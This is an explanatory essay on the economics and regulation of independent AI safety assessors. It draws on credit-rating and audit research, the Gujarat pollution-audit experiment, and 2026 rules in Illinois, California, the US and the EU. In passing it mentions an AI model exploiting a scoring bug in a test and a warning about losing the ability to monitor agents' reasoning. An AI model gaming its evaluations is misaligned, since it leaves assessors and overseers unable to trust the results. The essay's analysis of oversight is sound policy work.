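Adding a competitor can make ratings worse, as Fitch's growth may have done in corporate credit ratings, so there is little reason to expect that more raters alone would make AI ratings more accurate. The better reason to worry about concentration is that regulators and clients come to depend on a few firms. A regulator might hesitate to suspend one of the Big Four, even if the firm deserved it, because the largest companies would be left with three auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on METR, and neither could quickly replace it.

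### Ways to widen the supply

Open standards are cheap and can lower fixed costs if they come with shared tools. In the earlier example, tools that cut each assessor's fixed costs from $3 million to $1 million would let six firms, each with two clients, charge $700,000 per audit instead of $1.7 million. But a fault in the shared tools would affect all six firms. Assessors could reduce this risk by adding some private tests.

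Joint audits address the reputation problem by having a small firm work alongside a large one. Britain considered a version called managed shared audit, but *Big Four continue to dominate audit market* (Hinks, 2023) reports that the government left the necessary bill out of its legislative programme. AB magazine's *Fingers in pies* later reported that the government had shelved its audit reforms altogether, so there are no British results to learn from.

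Britain does have a milder rule for credit ratings. A company that plans to use two or more agencies should consider one with a market share of 10% or less, and must record its decision if it doesn't appoint one. The combined share of the six small agencies rose from 7.9% in 2021 to 10.0% in 2022, then fell to 8.4% in 2024. Requiring companies only to consider a smaller agency doesn't seem to achieve much. For AI, requiring a second assessor would be more effective, but it would also take more of the developer's time and give more people access to its secrets.

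Mandatory rotation makes a client change its assessor after a fixed period. It may keep an assessor from becoming too friendly with a client, but it is a weak remedy for concentration because a company can rotate between dominant firms, as all 29 FTSE 350 companies that switched did. In AI, rotation could do real damage at present, because a developer might have to replace a team that had spent two years learning its systems with one that had never seen them, and it might not find a replacement at all. Rotating only one member of a pair of assessors would preserve some of that knowledge.

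The FRC is trying to help smaller audit firms directly. Those that agree to invest in their quality systems may face fewer formal inspections in 2026 and 2027, which gives them time to grow. This is somewhat risky, because the regulator finds lower quality at these firms. A similar scheme for AI would be safer if new assessors started with low-risk systems, or if an experienced assessor repeated part of their work.

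Public evaluators don't need fees from developers and can take on work that no private firm finds profitable. They can also train people who later start or join private assessors. But a government institute that did all the testing would be a monopoly too, and ministers might cut its budget or dislike its findings. Singapore and Korea got different results for the same agent, which shows why several institutes are better than one. A public evaluator could also retest a random sample of private assessors' work, which would give newcomers an independent record to show potential clients.

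A consortium would let specialists bid for a full audit together. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia or subcontracting where one organisation lacks the range of expertise needed. One member could examine cyber risks, another biological risks and a third the company's governance, and they could share secure premises and perhaps a computing budget. This suits AI well because a small group could enter the market without hiring experts in every field.

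The consortium itself risks becoming the only supplier. If five assessors with 20% each formed a single permanent body, the HHI would rise from 2,000 to 10,000, even though no firm had disappeared. Temporary consortia would be safer, with different members for different audits and a right for each member to publish its own dissent. At least one qualified assessor should also stay outside each consortium to be available to check its work.

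## Who pays the assessor, and the effect on grades

An assessor can check a rival's work more freely if it doesn't depend on the same client for money. In credit rating and financial audit, it usually does, because the party being rated or audited pays the assessor's fee. This arrangement is called issuer-pays. For example, a company that sells bonds pays S&P to rate them, and investors can see the rating for free.

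Until about 1970, credit rating agencies mostly sold their ratings to investors. It was hard to make money this way, because investors could copy a rating and pass it on. Issuers don't mind copying, since they want as many people as possible to see a good rating. AI assessors that sold reports to insurers would have the same problem, because an insurer that bought a report on Larkfield could quickly share the grade with every other insurer.

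The switch to issuer-pays provides some evidence of how payment affects ratings. Moody's began charging issuers a few years before S&P did, and *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched in 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The increase came in bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where an agency had the most to gain from being generous. This is good evidence that payment mattered, although S&P could also have been too harsh before the switch.

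### How honest raters produce inflated grades

Published grades can be too high even if every rater is honest. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed this in a 2009 model of rating shopping, which means seeking several opinions and publishing or buying only the most favourable. It works like this:

1. A company asks several raters for an opinion on the same thing.
2. Each rater gives an honest estimate, which contains some error.
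3. The company sees all the estimates and publishes the highest.
4. Readers treat it as a typical opinion, because they don't know about the others or don't allow for them.

Suppose Larkfield deserves a C, and each rater is equally likely to give it a B, a C or a D. The raters' errors are independent. If B counts as 3, C as 2 and D as 1, the grade that Larkfield publishes will depend on how many raters it asks:

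| Raters asked | Chance of publishing a B | Chance of a C | Chance of a D | Average published grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 56% | 33% | 11% | 2.44 |
| 3 | 70% | 26% | 4% | 2.67 |
| 5 | 87% | 13% | 0.4% | 2.86 |

With three raters, the average published grade is two-thirds of a grade too high, even though nobody has lied and the three opinions still average a C.

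The inflation grows with the raters' disagreement. If each rater were equally likely to give an A, a C or an F, asking three of them would raise the average by 1.33 points instead of 0.67. If they always agreed, Larkfield would gain nothing by asking more than one. Skreta and Veldkamp therefore expect more shopping for complicated securities than for simple bonds. AI companies are probably more like the complicated securities, because their raters already disagree widely.

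A reader who knew that Larkfield had asked three raters could subtract 0.67 and be right on average. But readers can't tell from a single published B whether it was the only opinion or the best of five.

The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI grade companies without their commission or consent, so a company can't shop for a grade and can only choose which one to quote. Meta, for example, would presumably quote SaferAI instead of AI Lab Watch. Private testing leaves more room for shopping, because a developer could hire three laboratories under confidentiality agreements and publish only one report. It could also choose an assessor who wants to examine whatever the company does best.

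### When the rater wants the sale

Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro added dishonest raters in *The Credit Ratings Game*, published in 2012. In their model, a company sees a rating before deciding whether to buy it, so a rater that gives bad news may earn nothing. A simplified version of the rater's choice is to inflate the rating if:

F > q × R

A rater gains from inflating a rating when the fee F is larger than the expected loss qR, where q is the chance that someone later exposes the inflated rating and R is the future business the rater would then lose. Suppose the fee is $500,000 and the future business is worth $4 million. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss is $200,000, so the rater earns more by inflating. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss rises to $800,000, which is more than the fee, so the rater does better by rating honestly.

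The model predicts more rating inflation in good times, when few borrowers default and more investors take ratings on trust. It also predicts that competition between raters can do harm, because a company that dislikes one rater's grade can go to another. AI raters would currently have a low q, because they have no equivalent of defaults to show that a grade was too generous.

Bolton and colleagues recommend that the client pay before it learns its rating, so that the rater isn't rewarded for a favourable one. They also recommend that the rater publish every rating it produces, so that the client can't hide an unfavourable one. Even under both rules, the client can hire a more lenient rater the following year.

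### Fitch's growth and what competition did to ratings

In their 2011 paper, *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn used the growth of Fitch to look for the harmful effect of competition in real ratings. Fitch became a serious rival to Moody's and S&P faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings were also less closely related to bond yields, the returns that investors demand for taking on risk, and predicted defaults less well. The last finding is the most worrying, since higher ratings alone could mean that the companies had become safer.

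But Fitch didn't enter industries at random. In 2015, Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang argued that unmeasured differences between industries explained the link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings. Once they allowed for these differences, they found no link. Their result considerably weakens the case against competition, though it doesn't show that competition helps.

Two other newcomers seem to have improved the quality of ratings. When S&P began rating insurers, a market that A.M. Best had dominated, it set stricter standards than A.M. Best for an equivalent grade. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips reported in 2012 that the insurers who sought a second rating were stronger than average for their A.M. Best grade, so they presumably wanted to stand out. Han Xia reported in 2014 that the quality of S&P's ratings of a company improved after Egan-Jones, which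 is paid mostly by investors, began to cover that company.

A new assessor's effect on grades therefore probably depends on what it is rewarded for. An AI assessor paid by insurers could embarrass a lenient competitor, while one that needs developers' fees might have to be lenient too.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

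Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this for some plants and not others. They reported the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

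- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no say.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and took the same measurements again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the independent staff.

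Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules. If emissions followed a bell curve, the average plant under the new rules would be cleaner than about 58% of plants under the old rules, instead of 50%. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which also faced the greatest threat from the regulator.

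Because the researchers chose the plants at random, both effects can be attributed to the package as a whole. They can't be attributed to any single part, since every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement wasn't simply due to hiring better people. The bonus for accuracy began in the second year, but comparing the two years gives only weak evidence of its effect, because other things could have changed in the meantime.

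The parts might need each other. If no one checked the readings, an auditor with a guaranteed fee could stay at home and invent them. A plant could still replace an auditor for reporting honestly if there were checks but no random assignment. The pool changed both who paid auditors and how much they earned, and a higher fee might have improved some audits even if the plants had kept paying it.

For pollution to fall, plants must also have expected the regulator to act on honest reports, because a report doesn't reduce pollution by itself. Similarly, honest grades for AI companies might change little if nobody with power over the companies used them.

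An experiment could separate the effects of random assignment and independent checks by giving some companies randomly assigned auditors, some independent checks, some both and some neither. There are too few frontier developers for this, but it might work with ordinary AI products, such as hiring tools. Checks would be easiest for tests that a second team can repeat. An auditor's view of whether a company's managers take safety seriously is much harder to check than a smoke reading.

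### Where AI assessors get their money

There is no standard way yet of paying AI assessors. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic is directly funding Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test Anthropic's safeguards and the behaviour of its models, which is an issuer-pays arrangement. Anthropic defended this arrangement by citing the urgency of the work, and thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Issuer-pays may become more common, because Illinois will require large developers to commission their own outside auditors from 2028 (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

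METR relies on donations and says it takes no money from frontier developers. It announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round the same month. Its investors will presumably want revenue eventually, and AI developers are obvious customers.

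Developers also give assessors things other than money. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, and it is supplying Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power for their current projects. An assessor may need access to models more than a fee. Suppose a nonprofit with a $5 million grant specialises in testing unreleased models. If a developer withdraws access after a harsh report, the nonprofit keeps its grant but can no longer test that developer's unreleased models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised a similar worry with CNBC, asking whether an auditor would stop getting work after an unfavourable report.

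Government money doesn't solve this either. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't run proper tests of the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own outside testing had confirmed that the safeguards worked, and the public had to rely on that statement.

The terms of OpenAI's November programme show how much a client can control without paying a fee. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can speak to. thezvi quotes more of Apollo's terms. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but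 not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

That last right is very valuable because readers who learn that OpenAI declined to confirm three statements have a reason to be suspicious, which they wouldn't have if the report had been shortened without telling them. But the right doesn't help with problems that no employee mentioned, and employees who fear for their jobs may not mention much.

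### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigators.

According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak gave a similar account in posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes he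 was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

OpenAI denies this. It said the three had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information, and cited a "significant breach of trust". According to a press report quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which urged it to keep working with outside assessors.

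The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't published what it thinks the researchers did, and the researchers can't easily disprove an accusation they say they never received in detail. A company can have good reasons for keeping such details private, but without them outsiders can't tell a genuine breach from a pretext.

Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was one of the four assessors OpenAI named in November. Balesni also said former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because staff who don't know what they are allowed to say may say much less than the rules permit. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a rule on what employees may tell an assessor and letting someone outside their chain of command decide disputed cases.

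### Conflicts without a fee

SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which it ranked third of the 12 it rated. Its researchers may have been lenient in judging their own advice. But the rating could be higher even without leniency, if SaferAI advised G42 to do the things SaferAI thinks important and then rated it on those same things. Readers can partly check this from the reasoning that Stelling and colleagues published. A simpler precaution would have been to ask someone outside SaferAI to score G42.

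Shares and job prospects can also bias an assessor. Tech Policy Press points out that assessors who used to work for AI companies may still hold shares that they can't sell yet. An assessor with $400,000 of Larkfield's shares would lose $20,000 if their report cut the company's value by 5%. Others may hope that a company they assess will hire them. OpenAI at least recognises the problem, as its protocols for assessors cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

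thezvi cites a report that OpenAI, Goodfire's client, considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down. He also thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Turning down that much money is some evidence of independence, but the possibility of another offer could influence a company's owners more than any audit fee.

Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a broader complaint about the assessors as a group. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* traces the links between AI companies, evaluators and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has funded much of the work on AI risk. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that help to set up evaluators. Staff move between all three. For example, he mentions a METR board member and former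 METR executive who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. He asks how people would feel about such links if the companies were BP and Shell.

The oil comparison is fair about the money but less convincing about motives. Few people who fund oil inspectors see oil as a threat to humanity, but many of these donors and staff think AI could kill everyone. That shared outlook could make them too harsh on the developers as easily as too lenient. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for example, was not lenient towards OpenAI.

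Bak-Coleman's chart shows who is connected to whom, which isn't evidence that any finding was wrong. But his main concern is whether the public can trust the evaluators, and he borrows a test from METR's own conflict policy. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment", and some reasonable people clearly would.

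A shared outlook probably does more damage through what assessors leave out. If two teams both worry mainly about loss of control, neither may look hard at whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Adding an assessor from consumer protection or medicine would help more than adding another with the same outlook. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluators, asks companies to use several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. It also says evaluators shouldn't be owned by frontier developers, do other significant business with them or accept rewards that depend on the evaluation's findings.

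Those conditions seem like a sensible minimum. An assessor could still share donors, staff or opinions with the others, and a developer could still pay an ordinary fixed fee.

### Which remedies people have tried

Most of the proposed remedies have had some kind of trial, though none with AI companies:

| Remedy | Where people have tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Gujarat, together with assignment and checks | The package made reports more honest and cut pollution |
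| Assignment by a third party | Gujarat, as part of the same package | No separate result |
| Publishing every commissioned rating | Economic theory, and partly in New York from 2008 | No clear result |
| Liability for assessors | US credit ratings after 2010 | Lower ratings and more false warnings, but no better accuracy |
| Rewards for finding faults | A computer model | Can drive good auditors out |

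Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a pooled fund for AI assessments in Tech Policy Press in 2025. Leading developers would each contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company based on the spending figures Koivula and Tlaie cite. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference. Koivula and Tlaie were fellows at the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, both of which assess AI companies and might benefit from such a fund.

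The amounts look adequate, since even the smallest contribution would probably pay for several audits at the second AI Assurance Level. Control of the fund is a harder problem. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should convene the first members and provide the first money. If the developers could influence who ran the fund, they might shop for a lenient assessor together instead of separately. They could also stop paying. A fund can choose an assessor, but it can't force a company to let the assessor in, as the Gujarat regulator could.

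In 2010 the US Congress considered having a board assign rating agencies to complex securities, but it instead asked the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC didn't adopt it. In AI, random assignment needs a pool of assessors who could all do the job. If only METR can investigate a certain kind of incident, random assignment won't change who does it. It would be easier to start with narrower work, such as standard cyber tests.

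Mandatory publication is the most direct remedy for shopping. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the three big agencies that came close to requiring it for securities backed by home loans. Issuers had to pay for an agency's initial review even if they then chose another, and the agencies had to disclose which deals they had reviewed. Hardly anyone was issuing such securities by then, so the agreement was a poor test of the idea. An AI version could be quite cheap. A developer would enter each assessment in a public register when it commissioned it, naming the assessor and the question. Readers could then see that Larkfield had asked three laboratories and published one report, even if the other two were withheld because they contained secrets. The rule would also have to cover informal previews, or developers would shop before they signed anything.

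Liability makes an assessor pay for a bad report. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 increased this liability for American rating agencies, but Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found no sign that corporate bond ratings became more accurate afterwards. The agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative to investors. They seem to have protected themselves by rating more pessimistically. AI assessors might do the same, and small nonprofits might stop offering opinions at all. Liability for recklessness or for inventing results would be less likely to have these effects than liability for every missed fault.

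In *Both eyes open*, Bova et al. (2024) use a mathematical model to argue that rewarding auditors for each fault they find can destroy the market for good audits, even though it seems an obvious way to prevent leniency. In the model, careful auditing costs more, and companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide how safely to behave.

Suppose careful work costs an auditor an extra $500,000 per client, and the auditor earns $2 million for each fault it finds. If half of all developers are unsafe and a careful audit catches 80% of those, the expected reward is $800,000 per client, which more than covers the extra cost. If developers then respond to the careful audits by behaving better, and only 10% are still unsafe, the expected reward drops to $160,000. Careful work now loses the auditor money because the audits improved developers' behaviour, so the auditor will probably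 stop being careful.

Bova and co-authors recommend paying auditors unless someone finds that they missed a fault they should have caught. Suppose the government pays $1 million per audit on those terms. A careful auditor's client behaves safely, so the auditor keeps the money and earns $500,000 after costs. A careless auditor's client stays unsafe, so the auditor risks losing the payment. If the government has a 60% chance of discovering the missed fault, the careless auditor can expect to earn $400,000, less than the careful one. If the chance is only 40%, the careless auditor can expect $600,000, and the scheme fails to make careful work more profitable.

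They also find that paying auditors has a weaker effect with about ten AI companies, which is closer to the real number, than with 50. The scheme also needs a government that can catch what auditors miss. Gujarat did this by sending people to measure the smoke again. Britain's institute couldn't do the equivalent for GPT-5.5, so a government would have to secure its own access to the models before it could pay auditors this way.

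## What happens when the law relies on audits and ratings

A government that can't check auditors' work can still require developers to hire them, as Illinois has decided to do. A government could also control who may audit, or reward companies that get a good result. These choices affect how many audits companies buy, who can sell them and how tempting it is to inflate the findings.

### Requiring, licensing and rewarding

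A law that requires audits immediately creates demand for them, which helps new assessors. But if the result has no consequences, a developer has little reason to want a thorough audit and may choose the assessor that charges the least and asks for the fewest documents.

Licensing creates no demand by itself. It can keep out incompetent assessors, and a licence may help a small firm that buyers have never heard of. It also adds costs that a large firm can bear more easily. A licence can discourage inflated ratings if the state is willing to revoke it. In the earlier example of rating inflation, the rater's $500,000 fee outweighed an expected loss of $200,000 from a 5% chance of exposure. If exposure also meant losing its licence, and $12 million in business, the expected loss would be $600,000 and the rater would do better to rate honestly.

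When the law rewards a good audit result, companies will want a good result, which may not be an accurate one. Suppose Larkfield expects lawsuits to cost it $10 million a year, and a clean certificate would halve that. It would pay up to $5 million a year for the certificate, but might pay nothing for an accurate report that it doesn't deserve one. Fees that high would attract new assessors, but the most lenient would have an advantage.

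### How American law came to depend on credit ratings

American regulators used credit ratings long before they specified which agencies' ratings counted. In 1936 they barred banks from buying bonds that rating manuals classed as speculative. From 1975 the SEC let securities firms hold less capital against bonds with high ratings from agencies it recognised, and similar rules later covered money market funds and banks. These rules rewarded high ratings and also served as a licence for the agencies, since a high rating made a bond cheaper to hold only if it came from a recognised agency.

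The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that credit rating agencies were selling "regulatory licences". An issuer might pay for a high rating that gave investors no new information, because the rating changed what the law allowed investors to do.

In *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010), Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan tested whether rules that rely on ratings change what companies pay to borrow. The rating agency DBRS was already rating many companies when the SEC recognised it in 2003. Afterwards, a company's interest rate was 0.39 percentage points lower if DBRS rated it one step higher than the other recognised agencies did, which would save $390,000 a year on a $100 million loan. The effect was larger near the boundary of investment grade, where the rules mattered most. This suggests that the rules contributed to it, though recognition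 may also have made investors trust DBRS more. The result also shows that new agencies without recognition were at a disadvantage, because a high rating from them was worth less to the companies they rated.

A reward of this kind can also lower the quality of ratings. In a 2013 model by Christian Opp, Marcus Opp and Milton Harris, a small regulatory advantage for high ratings can make ratings either more or less informative. If the advantage is large enough, the rating agency stops investigating and just gives high ratings.

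After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and write their own standards of creditworthiness. Bank regulators now define an investment-grade borrower as one with an adequate capacity to repay. Each bank has to make that judgement itself, and may consult a rating but can't rely on it alone.

This removed some of the legal value of a high grade but did little to open the market to competition, and the three big agencies still dominate it. The act didn't change private contracts, bond indices or state insurance rules, which still required ratings. In 2020 the Federal Reserve itself used ratings to decide which companies' bonds it could buy during the pandemic.

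Replacing ratings doesn't necessarily make a rule stricter. In 2009, state insurance regulators stopped using credit ratings for mortgage securities and hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate losses instead. Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi found that the change removed insurers' capital buffers against unexpected losses on these securities. Insurers then became more likely to keep securities that the rating agencies had downgraded.

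Assessors can also gain leverage over regulators when the law requires their work. Dodd-Frank made credit rating agencies liable as experts when an issuer quoted their ratings in a prospectus, so the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. But SEC rules required some issuers of asset-backed securities to include ratings, so in July 2010 the SEC let those issuers leave them out. If an AI law required a report from one of three licensed auditors, and all three withdrew over liability, the state would have to choose between suspending the rule and stopping companies that could not comply.

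### The rules as of December 2026

None of the five main sets of rules requires a grade. They differ on almost everything else:

| Rule | Who is covered | Who may assess | Independence | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Any competent third party | No financial interest in either direction, and no fee that depends on the result | A summary and a redacted report |
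| California SB 813 | AI auditors that want state designation | Designated organisations, though nobody has to hire one | Designation criteria must consider conflicts, control by the client and fees tied to results | The designation criteria, but not necessarily any audit |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors checking compliance with state law, from 2029 | Registered auditors | No auditing one's own work and no job talks during the audit | Details of the auditor, while the audit report goes to the client |
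| White House accord | Six companies that signed | An outside auditor or evaluator | "Independent", without detailed rules | No public report specified |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Qualified outside evaluators | Evaluators must be independent | A summary where needed to assess or reduce risk |

#### Illinois

Of these laws, only Illinois's requires developers to hire an auditor every year. California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but without this requirement (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work, and compares it with audits under the EU's Digital Services Act.

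Audits under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begin in 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with its duties, including following its own safety framework, and must describe any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, explain the audit methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer has 30 days to publish the report.

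The weak point is that the company writes the framework it is audited against. If Larkfield found its danger threshold inconvenient, it could raise the threshold, publish the change with a justification, and pass the next audit. The act requires the company to describe its approach to thresholds but doesn't set any. An auditor who thought the new threshold was reckless could still truthfully report that Larkfield had complied.

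The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, although the company can require the auditor to review them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The company may redact the report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must explain why. The act lets the attorney general see the report on request, but with the same redactions, so the state may struggle to check whether they were justified.

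The fines are small for companies of this size. Skipping the audit can cost up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. An audit at the second AI Assurance Level would cost $1 million or more by its proposers' estimate, so a company that cared only about money might prefer the first fine, though the publicity would probably matter more. The attorney general can seek the same fines when a company breaks its own framework, whatever the auditor concluded.

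#### California

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September. SB 813 creates a state designation for assessors, and AB 1405 creates a register. Neither law requires developers to commission an audit.

The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, taking account of matters such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity. Designated organisations must report each year on their methods and changes to their funding.

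LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarises an early version of the bill in which certification could have protected developers in civil cases through a legal presumption. A California Assembly analysis of a later version describes a state commission and assessments against "advanced safety standards". None of these provisions became law. Under the law, an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

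Demand for designated assessors will therefore depend mostly on insurers, business buyers and other governments. An insurer might accept assessments only from designated organisations, which would make the designation valuable even though the state doesn't require anyone to use a designated assessor. That could help small assessors that qualify, or shut out good ones that don't apply.

AB 1405 is closer to a compulsory licence, but it does little to test competence in advance. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor supplies its certifications, its procedures and the basis for any claims of accuracy. The state publishes these with a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. It can remove an auditor for breaking the rules, after giving the auditor a chance to respond or correct the problem.

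The independence rules are more detailed than Illinois's. For instance, an auditor can't assess a control it designed, or assign anyone who, while employed by the client in the past 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Each report must also list gaps in the auditor's access. Licensed accountants still have to register, but they satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards. This saves them from having to follow two sets of rules, but it may give large accounting firms an early advantage.

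Fees could be another barrier. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the state agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to carry out. If the final version cost $5 million a year and 50 auditors split the cost equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. The fee would be far lower if thousands of auditors of hiring tools and other ordinary AI products registered, or if the state covered part of the cost.

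#### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September is a promise by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page text with four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside assessor and a committee of independent board members. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

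The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator" to do the outside assessment, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company could therefore choose someone who tests its monitoring software instead of someone who checks whether managers follow its safety policy. The assessor reports to the board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, though the companies promise to meet regularly to develop standards.

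The government has since added deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported after a meeting on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The deadlines make it easier to notice if a company breaks its commitments, but the companies still choose their auditors.

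The accord probably couldn't replace the Illinois audit. Illinois lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

#### The European Union

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but companies that sign and follow it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding. Those that don't, such as Meta, which declined to sign in 2025, must show compliance another way. Companies therefore benefit more from following a process than from getting a good result.

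Its safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers must have qualified outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable in such a small market, but it weakens the demand that might attract new evaluators.

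Developers send the EU's AI Office their own account of a model's risks, along with any available outside reports. The public may see only a summary. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The argument over licensed private assessors

Supporters of licensing argue that it would let a state use expertise that private assessors have and governments lack. METR and Apollo have people who have spent years studying frontier models, and a state agency might take years to hire comparable staff. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit such people, but few American states could afford to copy it.

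Private assessors can also change a test quickly. If a model learns to exploit a scoring bug in March, an assessor can fix the test in April, while a legislature may not meet again until the following year. Licensing slows this down if the state has to approve each method. California's agency has until 2028 just to set its criteria, and some of the tests applicants use today will be useless by then.

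Another argument for having several assessors is that they will find faults that one method misses, but this helps only if clients reward them for finding faults. All three American state laws and both voluntary schemes let developers choose their own assessors, whereas the Gujarat experiment took that choice away from the firms being audited.

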